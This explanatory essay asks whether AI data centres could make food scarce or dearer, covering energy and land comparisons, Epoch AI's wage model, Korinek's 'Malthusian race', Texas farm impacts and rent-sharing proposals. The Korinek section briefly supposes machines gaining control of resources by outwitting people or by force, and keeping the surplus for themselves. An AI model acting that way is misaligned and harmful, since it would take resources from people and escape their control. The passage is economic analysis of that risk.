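A person who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Eight billion people therefore need food energy at a rate of 0.8 trillion watts. Data centres averaged 0.055 trillion watts of electricity in 2025, about 7% as much. At that year's growth rate of 17%, they would be using as much energy as people eat by about 2042. If machines used enough power to warm the planet as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would, they would use 2,500 times as much energy as people eat.

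Growing food takes much more land than these figures suggest, because plants store very little of the sunlight they receive. A hectare of wheat yields roughly 3.5 tonnes a year, enough energy for about 15 people. A hectare of solar farm generates around 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run 75 H100s with their servers and cooling, or 5,000 machines as efficient as a brain.

The world already grows enough food for everyone. The food supply is nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person a day, yet FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that 645 million people faced hunger in 2025. That was 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.6% in 2022. Even if each of them lacked 500 kilocalories a day, the total shortfall would be little more than 1% of the world's supply.

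Poverty explains much of the hunger. Nutrition Insight's *SOFI 2026* reports that 309 million of the hungry live in Africa, where two thirds of people can't afford a healthy diet. It also reports that the charity Action Against Hunger says it had to cut more than 60% of its staff because of aid cuts. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, 56.6% of Africans faced moderate or severe food insecurity in 2025, compared with 25.8% of people worldwide.

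War also keeps food from people. The SDG2 Advocacy Hub (2025) named Gaza, South Sudan and Yemen as driving up acute food insecurity. Larger harvests elsewhere don't help people who have no money or are cut off by fighting. People could therefore go hungry in a very rich machine economy, as they do today.

### How machines could make food dearer

Landowners tend to sell or rent to whoever pays most. A hectare of wheat brings in about $800 a year at $230 a tonne. A hectare of solar panels brings in about $35,000 a year if the electricity sells for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of that pays for the panels, but the rest can be enough to outbid a farmer.

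Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how this could affect a whole economy. Investors can build more machines, factories and AI workers, but they can't make more land. The following example uses a standard economic model of this kind. Suppose land accounts for 10% of the cost of most goods and 30% of the cost of food. If investors multiply labour and capital by 100 while the amount of land and the level of technology stay the same:

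| | Change |
|---|---|
| Total output | 63 times as much |
| Rent on land | 63 times as high |
| Wages | down 37% |
| Price of food | 2.5 times as high |
| Food an hour's wage can buy | a quarter as much |

Better technology could prevent this. In the example, a fourfold gain in farm productivity would let an hour's wage buy as much food as before. Epoch AI expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, but argues that progress must eventually slow while land stays fixed. The essay's author guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These guesses are not results of the model.

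Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That means there is some kind of work for which people give up less other production than machines would, even if machines are better at everything. Epoch AI accepts that this would leave people with work, but points out that the work might pay too little to buy food.

Machines also compete with farms for natural gas, the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs on gas burns enough in a year to make about 1.8 million tonnes of ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser. That is around 1% of world ammonia production. A hundred such data centres would burn about as much gas as it takes to make all the world's ammonia. They would still use only about 4% of the world's gas, so the price of fertiliser would depend on how quickly gas producers could increase output.

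### The Malthusian race

The economist Anton Korinek models how people and machines might share scarce resources. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both as entities that supply labour and use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves or multiply. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. The two groups have to share it:

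**what people use + what machines use = total output**

Suppose an extra machine adds five units of output a year and needs three to keep running. The other two could support more people, so machines and people benefit each other. If the machine adds only two units but still needs three, people are left with one unit less. Each new machine adds less as more of them share the same land and energy, so machines that help people at first can harm them if they keep multiplying.

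If people own the machines and want the largest profit, they will stop adding machines once a new one only just covers its own cost. This also leaves the most output for people. The danger is that machines keep the surplus, or keep multiplying after new ones no longer cover their cost. Korinek describes several ways machines could gain control of resources, none of which would require them to be conscious. They could start out with property, or accumulate it faster than people because they are more productive or more patient. They could also take it by outwitting people or by force.

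Korinek calls the contest a Malthusian race. Better chips keep lowering the cost of maintaining a machine, while a person needs about as much food as ever. People lose if some essential resource can't be expanded, machines can outbid them for it, and people can't use property or public support to pay for it instead.

Even then, people might not starve. Many already decide how many children to have based on the cost of housing and education. If land became very expensive, the population could shrink because families chose to have fewer children.

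### What data centres have done to farms so far

So far, data centres have had little effect on the total amount of farmland. Three major projects in Texas are expected to use at least 16,000 acres (Texas Tribune, 2026), or about 0.013% of the state's 126 million acres of farmland. If all 248 data centres planned in the state averaged the same size as these three, they would need about 1%. American farmland shrank by 2.51 million acres in 2025 from all causes, about 157 times the area of the three projects, according to USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026).

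The effect on individual farmers can be severe. Cheyenne Buerger, a farmer in Texas, lost rented land when his landlord sold 600 acres for a Google data centre. He had 60 days to finish growing his crop and leave.

Power supplies can take far more land than data centres. The first phase of a Google project near Hereford, Texas, will cover 3,700 acres, but a local rancher expects the site to exceed 180,000 acres once it includes solar and wind farms. Farmers can keep using most of the land between wind turbines, so agriculture would not lose all of that land.

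Water is a more serious concern in dry areas. Many farms in the Texas High Plains rely on the Ogallala Aquifer, which farmers have been draining faster than it refills. Robert Mace, a water researcher, told The Texas Tribune that a data centre is unlikely to make a neighbour's well run dry. But he gave a hypothetical example in which an aquifer that might have supported irrigation for 30 years could last only 25. Most of the plans he has seen use cooling systems that recycle their water.

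Farms are also paying more for electricity. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* cites a government forecast that American farms will spend $8.5 billion on electricity in 2026, up 48% from 2019. The Farm Bureau, which lobbies for farmers, lists data centres as one of several causes. General inflation accounts for more than half of the increase, and electricity is about 2% of what American farms spend.

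Competition for land would become much more serious if machines used many trillions of watts. Solar farms generating 16 trillion watts, more than four times the world's electricity output in 2025, would cover an area about a tenth the size of all cropland. If data centres' power use grew 25% a year, it would reach that level by about 2050. Developers could build many of the solar farms in deserts, but only if they could transmit the power to where it was needed.

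### How machines could make food cheaper

AI could also help farmers grow more on less land. It could help breeders predict which genes make a crop resist drought or disease, and robots could weed and water each plant separately. Breeders would still have to test new varieties in real fields over whole growing seasons. But with the population growing so slowly, even modest gains would free up land. If yields kept growing at 1.8% a year until the mid-2080s, farmers could feed 10.3 billion people as well as they feed people today, using less than half the cropland.

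Cheap energy would make it cheaper to water crops with desalinated seawater. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours. Growing a kilogram of wheat takes roughly 1.3 cubic metres of water, so growing it with only desalinated water would take about 4 kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 20 cents, almost as much as the wheat is worth. Electricity would have to become several times cheaper before desalination made sense for basic crops.

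Microbes could also produce food without farmland. Some can live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and their cells are rich in protein. If 20% of the electricity ended up as food energy, a hectare of solar panels could feed 200 people, compared with 15 for a hectare of wheat. Feeding 10.3 billion people this way would take about 5 trillion watts, or 1.4 times the world's electricity output in 2025. That is far too much now but would be a small share of the power used by machines that had grown to the planet's heat limit. Microbes might not supply a complete or appealing diet, and the process is still expensive.

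### Who could afford to eat

These technologies could make food plentiful without giving everyone the means to buy it. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept exporting grain while people who couldn't afford it starved.

If machines did almost all the work, people could still live on what they owned. In the earlier example, output grows 63-fold and land still earns a tenth of it, so rents alone are more than six times the economy's original output. If governments taxed half of the rent and shared it equally, everyone would receive about three times the original average income. Food would be 2.5 times as expensive, but people could still buy more of it with this payment than they could before. Someone who had only their wages could buy a quarter as much food as before.

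The form of these claims matters too. A fixed payment that covers someone's food today would cover only 40% of it if prices rose by a factor of 2.5, while a share of land rents would grow with the rents. Korinek suggests regular subsistence incomes, or reserving some resources for people by restricting what they can do with their property rights. If people could sell their shares, some would spend the money and have nothing left when food prices rose. Restrictions on selling would prevent this, but only as long as governments could enforce them.
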